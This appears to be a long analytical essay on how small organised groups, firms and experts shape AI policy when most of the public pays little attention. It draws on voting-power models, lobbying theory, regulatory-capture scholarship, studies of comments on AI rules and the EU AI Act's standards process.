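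Imagine N indifferent voters who each toss a coin. Heads and tails nearly balance, and the lead that one side gets by luck has a standard deviation of √N votes. If k committed people all vote the same way, they win with a probability of about

Φ(k/√N)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity comes out less than x standard deviations above its average. With a million coin-tossers the standard deviation is 1,000 votes, so 2,000 committed voters win about 97.7% of the time, although they make up only a fifth of one per cent of the electorate. Among 100 million coin-tossers, 20,000 committed voters would do just as well.

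A few thousand people who cared about AI could decide real elections this way only if the indifferent voters made their choices independently, and real voters live through the same recessions and scandals. Suppose the chance that an indifferent voter sides with the bloc varies for everyone together, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A one-point swing moves 10,000 votes from one side to the other, changing the lead by 20,000, compared with the 1,000 that comes from luck. The 2,000 committed votes then equal only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the bloc wins about 54% of the time. It would need about 40,000 votes to get back to 97.7%.

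*On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) gives a general mathematical treatment of voters' influence. It finds that a voter's influence follows the square-root pattern only when votes are independent, and it describes Penrose's laws as fragile.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked the coin-tossing assumption against election results. If voters tossed coins, percentage margins would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so they would be much narrower in large states than in small ones. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. Margins also depended only weakly on the number of voters in elections for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments.

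They then tested whether shared swings were responsible. Using the presidential vote in each congressional district, they shifted every year's national result to an exact tie and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. This removed the national, regional and state swings but kept the differences between districts. The best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly what coin-tossing implies, which is strong evidence that shared swings cause the rule to fail in real elections.

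A one-point swing is also modest. Gelman and colleagues mention a presidential election forecasting model that they consider fairly accurate, whose errors for individual states were about 3.5 points. With a shared swing of that size, a bloc of 2,000 committed voters among a million would win about 51% of the time. A serious AI accident shortly before an election might move opinion even more, and the bloc's votes would hardly matter.

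Opposition also weakens a committed bloc, even if every other voter decides by an independent coin toss. A rival bloc cancels its votes one for one, so with 2,000 votes on each side, each bloc has a 50% chance of winning. With 2,000 against 1,500, the larger bloc's chance is about 69%. Penrose's arithmetic is most favourable to a committed group with no organised opponents, but AI companies and their critics both face organised opposition.

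### When most people stay at home

Indifferent people often don't vote at all, which helps a committed group much more than if they voted at random. If the shared swing is still one point but only 100,000 indifferent people vote instead of a million, the swing changes the lead by 2,000 votes instead of 20,000. The same 2,000 committed voters then win about 84% of the time instead of 54%.

American local elections provide a test, because many places hold them on a different day from national and state elections, and far fewer people vote. Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, argued that these "off-cycle" elections favour whichever group is largest and best organised. Its members vote regardless of the date, and it can also remind sympathisers to vote and drive them to the polls, without doing the same for opponents. An extra 500 votes are much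 more likely to decide an election with 10,000 ballots than one with 40,000.

Anzia tested this on school boards. Teachers' unions are usually the strongest organised group in school board elections, and they want higher pay nearly everywhere, so salaries give a rough measure of their influence. Using a federal survey of 4,421 school districts, Anzia found that those with off-cycle elections paid new teachers with bachelor's degrees 1.5% more than other districts. The difference was 3.8% for teachers with master's degrees and ten years' experience, and 4.2% for the best-qualified teachers. This pattern fits earlier claims that unions respond more to their senior members.

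Districts that vote on different days may also differ in other ways, so Berry and Gersen (2011), in *Election Timing and Public Policy*, compared the same districts before and after a change in election timing. California allowed school boards to move from odd-year to even-year elections in 1986, and about two-thirds of districts had done so by 2008. Turnout rose by more than 150%. If low turnout had been inflating teachers' pay, pay in the districts that switched should have fallen relative to other districts. The effects were small, did not hold up across different statistical methods, and were zero in Berry and Gersen's preferred analysis. Test scores hardly changed either.

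Results from city government also conflict. *Election timing and the political influence of the organized*, Anzia's dissertation, extends the argument from school boards to California's cities and finds a similar advantage for firefighters. *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing*, which covers cities and counties, finds that holding local elections alongside national ones raises turnout considerably but has few political consequences.

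Comparing a district with itself is more convincing, although California's boards chose whether to switch, and those with the strongest unions may have been slowest to do it. The true effect on pay is probably smaller than Anzia's estimate, and even that estimate is modest given how few people outside the group often voted. Berry and Gersen suggest one reason is that people who normally ignore school elections might vote if a board went too far in pleasing the union. Key thought politicians feared the anger of such people, who could be limiting the union's influence even without voting.

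Legislatures can make the organised group's task harder by moving local elections to the same day as statewide or federal ones. Hajnal et al. report in *Election Dates and Voter Knowledge* that several states, including Arizona and New York, have required this, and that every one of more than a dozen studies found higher turnout after such a move. Consultations on AI rules have no equivalent remedy because there is no busier polling day for them to join. Nor do votes among holders of cryptocurrency tokens, where turnout is often very low.

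### When voters believe advertisements

Companies have few votes of their own, but they can pay for campaigns that win other people's. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, a working paper they published in a journal in 1996, modelled what a party does when some voters study its policies and others respond to its advertising. The two parties have fixed positions on ideological questions such as abortion, but each chooses its other policies to win as many seats as possible. If they start out equally popular, party A's share of the seats is

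s = ½ + (1 − α) f [W(A) − W(B)] + α h [C(A) − C(B)]

Here α is the share of voters who are uninformed, W(A) is how well party A's policies would serve the average informed voter, and C(A) is party A's campaign spending. f measures how readily informed voters switch parties over policy, and h measures how readily uninformed voters switch because of campaign spending.

Without contributions, party A would choose the policy that is best for informed voters. A lobby that wants something else must donate enough to replace the seats the party would lose, so it has to pay at least

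[(1 − α) f / (α h)] × D

where D is the harm to the average informed voter. As the uninformed share grows, the party has fewer informed votes to lose by accepting the lobby's policy and more uninformed votes to win with the lobby's money. When half of voters are uninformed, (1 − α)/α equals 1, and when nine-tenths are, it equals one-ninth. A policy change that would have cost the lobby $9 million therefore costs it $1 million.

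With one lobby, each party ends up acting as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the lobby's welfare and informed voters' welfare. The party more likely to win gives the lobby's welfare more weight. Its promises are more likely to become policy, so the lobby gives it more money.

*Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters* (Baron, 1994) shows that contributions have this effect on only some kinds of policy. On "particularistic" policies, which benefit particular groups, candidates move apart once the share of uninformed voters is high enough, and further apart as it rises. On "collective" policies, both candidates adopt the position of the median informed voter, and contributions are zero. A tax break for one company's data centre would be particularistic, while a rule that every developer of powerful models must test them looks more like a collective policy.

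On that reading, the people who follow AI governance would settle the testing rule among themselves, without money. That is good for everyone else only if the median informed voter wants roughly what everyone else wants. The prediction also depends on Baron's assumption that interest groups take candidates' positions on collective policies as given and donate to help their favourite win. Grossman and Helpman dropped that assumption. Their groups can make a donation depend on the position itself, so they can influence general rules as well as private favours. This doesn't require an explicit bargain because, as Grossman and Helpman point out, supporters of gun control do not expect donations from the National Rifle Association.

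Both models also assume that uninformed voters respond to advertising without considering who paid for it. Vanberg (2005) drops this assumption in *Funding Asymmetries in Electoral Competition*. In this model, advertisements truthfully reveal information about the candidates, one party has richer supporters, and voters take that into account when they judge what they have and haven't heard. The party with more money then gets no unfair advantage. But voters can make this correction only if they know which side is richer, and those who ignore AI policy may not know that AI companies and their investors finance campaigns. Grossman and Helpman's assumption that voters are gullible is therefore probably more accurate for AI.

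### When everyone waits for someone else

Oversight also requires somebody to find out what went wrong and report it, and one person is often enough. Olson would have expected a large public to leave even this work undone. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed how that could happen, and linked the problem to earlier psychological research on the "diffusion of responsibility" among people who witness an emergency.

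Suppose n engineers have noticed the same flaw in an AI system. Reporting it costs the person who does so c, and if anyone reports it, everyone gains b, which is larger than c. Someone who reports ends up with b − c. Someone who waits gets b, unless all the others wait too. If each engineer stays silent with probability q, waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, reporting and waiting must be equally attractive, so q^(n−1) = c/b. The probability that nobody reports the flaw is therefore

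q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of reporting (c) is a tenth of the benefit to each person (b), the flaw goes unreported 1% of the time with two engineers, 3% with three and nearly 8% with ten, approaching 10% as the number grows. Each engineer has a 90% chance of reporting it when there are two, but only about a 2% chance when there are a hundred. An engineer who knows that nobody else can see the flaw always reports it, because b is larger than c. This is an argument for making a named person responsible for watching instead of relying on many people who might, although an appointed watcher can also be bribed, dismissed or wrong.

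The loss an engineer takes by reporting matters more than the number of engineers. If each engineer lost half of b by reporting, the flaw would go unreported a quarter of the time with two engineers and nearly half the time with many. If legal protection or anonymity cut that loss to a hundredth of b, the chance that nobody reported the flaw would be at most 1%, however many engineers there were.

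Laboratory evidence supports only part of the model. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested it with groups of different sizes in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*. As the model predicts, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. The model also predicts that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer, but in the experiment they were less likely to.

One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), everyone in a group except one unlucky member received $10. Anyone who had received the money could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky member would end up with as much as the volunteer, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Some people volunteered immediately, although waiting might have let somebody else pay. These "let-me-do-it"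 types, as Bergstrom and colleagues called them, made up 36% of participants when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced the donors' names, and 15% when it cost $4 and was anonymous.

If 15% of those who notice a flaw are like this, there is an 80% chance of at least one among ten people and a 96% chance among twenty. Adding potential watchers would then help, contrary to Diekmann's model. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people explain why Wikipedia and blood banks work, though such people would not be enough where most people must take part.

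However, raising the cost from $1 to $4 cut the let-me-do-it share from 36% to 19% even when donors got public credit, and Kokotajlo risked OpenAI shares worth vastly more than $4. A large, unorganised public may report a chatbot's mistakes well enough, since that takes only a few minutes. For warnings that could end a career, it seems safer to have someone whose job is to give them and whom the company cannot easily sack.

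Acting together can also reduce the burden on each volunteer. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a burden that falls steeply as more people volunteer. If the burden is small enough to begin with, larger groups can then become more likely to produce a volunteer. Open letters from AI company employees probably benefit from this, because a company may hesitate to fire a hundred critics even if it would fire one.

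Some kinds of oversight need nearly everyone to cooperate. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, give the example of a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored its security instructions. They find that large groups can sustain almost universal cooperation if the cost is low, but that as groups grow, a smaller initial share of shirkers is enough to make cooperation collapse. An agreement among AI developers to keep a dangerous model private might be similar, since one or two defectors could ruin it. Engaged outsiders cannot make up for a defector by being more committed.

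### When people copy one another

Many people who do not follow a subject take their opinion of it from others. Two well-known experiments suggest different answers to how a committed minority would fare among such people.

"Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention" (2018), by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues, reports an experiment with ten online groups of between 20 and 30 people. In each round, the software paired members off, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked them to name the person. Partners earned money if they chose the same name, and after enough rounds the whole group settled on one. The researchers then added confederates who always gave the same alternative name. Groups switched to the new name when confederates made up about a quarter of their members, and kept the old one when the share was smaller.

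This result is encouraging for campaigners, but a quarter is far more than the few per cent of Americans who seem to weigh AI heavily when they vote. The threshold also varies in Centola and colleagues' own model, depending on how many past encounters people remember. More importantly, nobody in the game cared which name won, as long as everyone used the same one. Companies that would lose money under a rule care a great deal and will not adopt it merely because others have. The experiment is better evidence about professional habits, such as whether AI researchers expect a new model to come with published safety tests. Winning over a quarter of a few thousand researchers is also much more realistic than winning over a quarter of the electorate.

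In "Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups" (2011), the animal behaviour researcher Iain Couzin and colleagues trained some golden shiners, small fish that swim in schools, to go to a blue target for food and others to go to a yellow one. Golden shiners are naturally drawn to yellow, so the yellow-trained fish had the stronger preference. When the researchers put six blue-trained fish with five yellow-trained ones, the school usually followed the minority to yellow. When they added five untrained fish, the school went to the majority's blue target more often, and with ten it did so more often still.

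The untrained fish mostly followed those around them, so they responded more to how many fish were heading each way than to how determined any fish was. Their presence weakened the influence of the minority's stronger preference and returned control to the larger side. Uninformed voters have the opposite effect in Grossman and Helpman's model, where a lobby's money buys more influence when there are more of them. The effects differ because uninformed people who copy those around them strengthen whichever view is more common, which on AI would be the demand for stricter rules, while those who follow advertising strengthen whichever side can pay for it.

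People probably do some of both, but experiments on fish cannot show how much of each. Fish can see which way their neighbours are swimming, while someone who never discusses AI has little idea what their neighbours think about it. Fish also have strong reasons to stay together, and they have no equivalent of private lobbying. Still, Couzin and colleagues disprove the general claim that uninformed members always make a group easier for a determined minority to control.

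In all these models, organisation gives a group an advantage, whatever its aims. Off-cycle elections would help an association of property developers as readily as a teachers' union, and a committed quarter could overturn a good convention as easily as a bad one. Grossman and Helpman describe one case where organised groups do no harm even though most voters are uninformed. If every voter belonged to exactly one interest group, and informed voters were a fair sample of the electorate, the lobbies' efforts would offset one another, and both parties would choose the policies that served voters best overall. AI companies already have lobbies, but the retired nurse who follows hospital funding would also need one for her interest in AI, and by Olson's reasoning she is unlikely to start or fund it.

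## How firms and experts come to shape rules that few others watch

A law on AI usually leaves most of the details to other bodies. A legislature may require companies to test their most powerful models, and an agency or standards committee then decides which models count as powerful and what a company must do to pass. Few voters have heard of these bodies, but the affected companies follow them closely, as do a few university researchers and campaign groups.

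Critics tend to call this outcome capture, a word that covers two different problems. In regulatory capture, an industry steadily shifts rules towards its own interests and away from the public's. In technocratic capture, a narrow group of experts makes decisions based on shared assumptions that the public may not hold. This can happen even if no company has tried to influence the experts.

### Proving that an industry has captured its regulator

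In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A licence requirement is often worth more to an industry than cash from the government, because it keeps out new firms, whereas cash would soon attract them to share it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

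He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with short hauls had the most to lose. If railways influenced the limits, states where the average rail haul was short should have had the strictest ones, and they did. States with more trucks on farms or better roads allowed heavier vehicles. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. States with worse roads may also have set stricter limits simply because heavy trucks do more damage to bad roads.

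Stigler's explanation for why voters put up with such rules is much like Downs's and Olson's. Politics delivers what majorities want strongly and much of what minorities want strongly, but disregards weak preferences, even those nearly everyone shares. Nine in ten Americans tell pollsters they want AI guardrails, but few vote on the issue, so this may be one of those weak preferences.

Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers attached it to his theory and found capture nearly everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that these writers inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, as Stigler had recommended. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always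 find some, whether or not they influenced the rule.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

1. An account of what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

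A famous letter that scholars have long quoted as proof that the railways captured their regulator fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of railways. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. It does show that at least one lawyer saw how useful a weak regulator could be for quieting public demand for a strong one, which is the danger that Wlezien's thermostat model implies.

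Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a testing rule for AI models would prevent $2 billion of harm a year at a cost of $500 million, and companies weaken it until it prevents only $1 billion at the same cost. The public has lost $1 billion, but it is still $500 million better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no rule, or with an entirely new rule and regulator. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. The distinction matters because Stigler's followers often treated any sign of capture as a reason to abolish the regulation, which in the example would cost the public another $500 million.

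The standard of proof for regulatory capture may be too high. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, points out that the book's editors can name perhaps no undisputed case that meets the standard. They thought the evidence of intent was incomplete even for their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board. At a panel reported in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016), the law professor Sidney Shapiro proposed a looser test, in which an agency that frequently adopts rules favouring the firms it regulates "raises at least an inference of capture".

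The two tests seem suited to different purposes. A scholar who claims that an agency is captured should have evidence of intent. But that evidence is usually in private emails and meeting notes, and a public that waited for it would rarely act. A series of rules that favour industry is enough reason for a legislature to demand those records.

### Experts who all think alike

Suppose a panel of computer scientists who have never taken company money must decide whether a program for screening job applicants is fair. They compare how often it wrongly rejects men and women, find little difference, and approve it. Many applicants might object to a program judging them at all, but the panel has no measure for that objection, so it leaves it out of the report. Carpenter and Moss would not call this regulatory capture, because no company influenced the decision, and a ban on industry funding for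 panel members would not change the result.

Companies often help to choose the experts. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, observes that governments defer many issues to expert committees whose members are company appointees or managers, which tilts the committees towards business. Companies can also influence what independent experts believe. Heinrich, in *Beyond formal politics*, calls this "epistemic business power", which includes firms' efforts to shape which problems and methods policymakers, experts and journalists take seriously. A company that succeeds at this then needs to lobby little, because the experts will sincerely reach the conclusion it prefers.

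The remedy still depends on the cause. Public funding and disclosure rules should help if the problem is industry money, but if it is the experts' shared training, the committee needs members with different training.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules about corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules determine who can buy a company and how easily, and so affect millions of jobs, but few voters think about them. Culpepper found that organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. He attributed this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, and thought campaign donations mattered less. Executive pay, which does make voters angry, turned out differently. He concluded in the last chapter that business power falls as an issue becomes more salient.

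Firms have even more influence over rules that few people watch when the subject is technical. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* explains that firms have influence over low-salience issues partly because governments need their expertise to understand complicated situations. A minister can reject a company's view on executive pay without an economist's help, but an AI company may employ most of the people who know how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

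Quiet politics can also help groups other than business. In Denmark, strong trade unions have used the same private channels effectively. Business can also win when an issue becomes public. Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but business associations persuaded many voters that a national inheritance tax would destroy small family firms, and the tax failed. Companies do best in public when they agree with one another. When they disagree, a government can exploit their divisions, as Britain's did with its large banks after the financial crisis.

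Culpepper sees the media as democracy's way of correcting quiet deals. Reporters want a scoop even when a large corporation owns their newspaper, and once they make an issue visible, politicians must consider voters. This works less well when people no longer get the same news, or distrust the news they do get. Bennett's objection to Zaller implies that the issue must also make a good story, and the definition of "substantial modification" in a technical standard probably never will.

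### Who turned up after the 2008 crisis

American financial reform shows what can happen when the public stops paying attention to an issue. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, when people were still furious about bank bailouts. Its Volcker rule banned banks from speculating on their own account but let them trade securities to serve customers. Because the same trade can look like either, Congress left several agencies to write a test for telling them apart.

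In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec examined what happened before the agencies published a first draft. Outsiders rarely see this stage, but the agencies had promised unusual openness about Dodd-Frank, so Krawiec could read the meeting logs of five federal bodies and roughly 8,000 letters from the public.

Despite their number, most of the letters gave officials little help in telling a customer trade from a gamble. The Faculty Lounge's *The Sausage Making of Financial Reform* (2011) reports that 7,316 of them, or 91%, were virtually the same form letter. The other letters from ordinary citizens averaged 86 words, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers* (2011), and seldom suggested how to interpret the rule. One asked the agencies to "Reinstate the Volcker Rule!" before it had come into force.

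The meetings were more lopsided. Public interest and advocacy groups had just 18, about as many as the bank JP Morgan Chase alone, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Nearly all of those 18 were group meetings, so each organisation had only a share of the official's time. Krawiec did not claim that the banks' access had changed the rule, and meeting logs alone could not show that it did.

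A few outsiders achieved much more than the people who sent form letters. Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, included lawyers and former employees of financial firms. For months its members met twice a week to go through the agencies' 298-page proposal line by line, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*. In February 2012, seven of them filed a 325-page letter, which Antilla (2012) ranked among the longest and most detailed of about 16,000 the agencies received. The agencies cited it many times when they published the final rule.

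In "After Dodd-Frank" (2016), the political scientists J. Nicholas Ziegler and John Woolley also found that a few reform groups still had influence after most of the public had stopped paying attention. That is encouraging for an engaged minority, though it is hard to find seven people with the necessary training and several months to spare, and a bank can easily hire more.

### Whether comments change rules

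American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence. In "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared what commenters asked for with how the rules changed. Agencies tended to move final rules towards what business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of commenters. Other groups' comments had no similar effect.

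Firms may shape rules because agencies favour them, or because they write better comments. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which are expensive to produce. Which explanation is right may hardly matter to households, since they cannot afford to produce such comments.

Agencies may also acknowledge comments without acting on them. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject them, probably to show a court that they had considered the arguments. The many citations of Occupy the SEC's letter therefore show that somebody read it, but not that it changed the rule.

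Libgober (2023) notes that many people suspect private meetings influence rules more than comments do. Meetings leave few written records, and many take place before an agency has published anything. By the time a draft appears, a company may already have got what it wanted, so a researcher comparing the draft with the final rule would see no change.

### How companies influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The channels that came up most often were these:

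| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influencing researchers through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management, or choosing what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |

Companies set the agenda partly by telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, and by publishing voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have better figures than anyone else. Another interviewee complained that this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a specialist discipline. When meetings are about benchmarks, campaigners who know what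 it is like to lose a job or a benefit to an algorithm have little to contribute.

Industry's advantage in advocacy came mostly from the number of its lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies can also capture academic research without paying anyone to change their mind, because they can fund researchers who already agree with them and because university laboratories often depend on them for the computers needed to study large models. As an example of information management, interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

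Companies also hired people who knew the officials. A former French minister, Cédric O, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from requirements. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Interviewees disagreed about how much this revolving door mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

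Even so, most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though most worried that capture might still lead to weak rules or none. Few shared Stigler's concern that large firms would use regulation to keep out small ones, and one remarked that a licence adds little to the barrier to entry when training a model costs a billion dollars. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Such employees might have defended some of the same contacts, sometimes rightly, as ordinary technical advice.

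Dickinson (2026) defends Stigler's concern in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written specially for AI are open to capture by the largest technology companies. The paper argues that lawmakers should mostly rely on general laws against fraud and injury, which are older than any of these companies and harder for them to influence. The argument has force, because a captured licensing regime would be worse than none. But general laws work through lawsuits, and a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm cannot sue over a pattern they have never been shown.

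*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for industry influence in 100 news articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 instances of behaviour matching known patterns of corporate capture. The most common involved narratives about regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation. This is good evidence of what companies and their allies were saying, or at least what reporters thought worth printing. It falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, because evidence that companies made a claim doesn't show that the claim changed a rule.

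#### Shared beliefs in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, where many witnesses came from technology companies. Leach argues that senators adopted three of the industry's beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead it. Senators sometimes left out the industry's own caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

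Whether the senators got these beliefs from industry is less clear. Leach quotes NVIDIA's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, told the senators that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion. Much of what Leach describes looks more like technocratic capture, in which legislators, academics and executives share the same picture of the future. Some of them believe it sincerely, and they may also believe it because parts of it are correct.

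The shared view still excluded an option that many citizens wanted. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't think a pause was going to happen, although two of that day's witnesses had signed the letter calling for one. A few months later, in January 2024, nearly twice as many Americans told pollsters they would rather slow AI down as said they would rather speed it up. The senators may have had good reasons to reject a pause, but they didn't have to give any because they believed it was impossible.

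### What 2,664 comments contained

Companies can capture an agency through the comment process by submitting so much technical material that officials and rival groups can't keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". AI companies seem well placed to do it, and in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do.

The researchers searched the Federal Register for requests for comment that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They found 40 dockets, or files of comments, from ten agencies, and used freedom of information requests to get comments that were not public. Of the 13,698 comments, they removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with attached reports and near-duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language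 model to extract every source cited in the comments and checked its output against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The table shows the number of citations in each group's comments as a multiple of the number in a business's comments. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that is small enough that it could be due to chance.

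| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses formed the largest group, with 709 comments, but they offered less documented evidence than any other group except individuals. They cited about 17 research articles and six legal sources for every 100 websites, which gives little sign that they were burying officials in technical literature. Information overload also came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews.

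Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often, either. About 56% of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation did so at least once, and just 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Of businesses' citations to their own research articles, 64% were to preprints, papers that no journal had yet reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. But preprints made up 42% of all citations to research, and after adjustment no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another.

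Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture AI regulators. They point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. They could not measure whether any citation influenced an official, because many of the dockets have not produced a rule.

Citing few sources is also weak evidence that a company had little influence. A company that reports what it saw inside its own model may cite nothing, but an official may still value that report above a dozen journal articles because nobody else could have supplied it. Trade associations often speak for the same businesses and cited more than three times as much law, so a company could leave the legal argument to its association and use its own comment for assertions.

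The paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished experts who widen policymakers' choices ("honest brokers") from those who argue for one choice ("issue advocates"). Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. That label is generous, because a campaigner can collect court cases, government reports and journal articles that all support the same position, and the study did not record which positions the cited sources supported.

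The public hardly appears in these results because the researchers removed short comments, which made up more than three-quarters of the total. Individuals wrote about 80% of these, and nearly all the rest were form letters. Removing them made sense in a study of evidence because, like the thousands of letters about the Volcker rule, they contained too little to analyse. An official looking for evidence may have disregarded them too.

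### Europe after the AI Act

The European Union passed the world's most extensive AI law in 2024, after about three years of loud argument. The quieter work of filling in the details came next. For instance, the AI Act requires systems used in hiring or policing to be accurate and robust, but technical standards are meant to specify how accurate and how robust. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to have obeyed the Act, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what the law requires.

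Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee. Experts join through their national standards organisations, and mostly need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's 143 members in January 2025 and counted more than half from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society. It also calculated that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry. These are a campaign group's classifications, and a consultant may have no client with a stake in the standard. Still, the committee decides partly political questions, such as how much risk to a person's rights is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on those, whoever employs them.

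The European Commission used a different method for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive versions. Model developers were also invited to separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that developers would have to follow the code, and it promised to give all participants summaries of them.

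Summaries help outsiders follow these discussions, but only after they have taken place. But access did not give every company what it wanted. When the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, saying that it went beyond the AI Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies would probably have accepted the code more readily if the industry had fully captured it.

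Meanwhile, the standards fell behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the "digital omnibus", that would postpone the Act's rules for many high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow. Birhane and colleagues note that in October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation.

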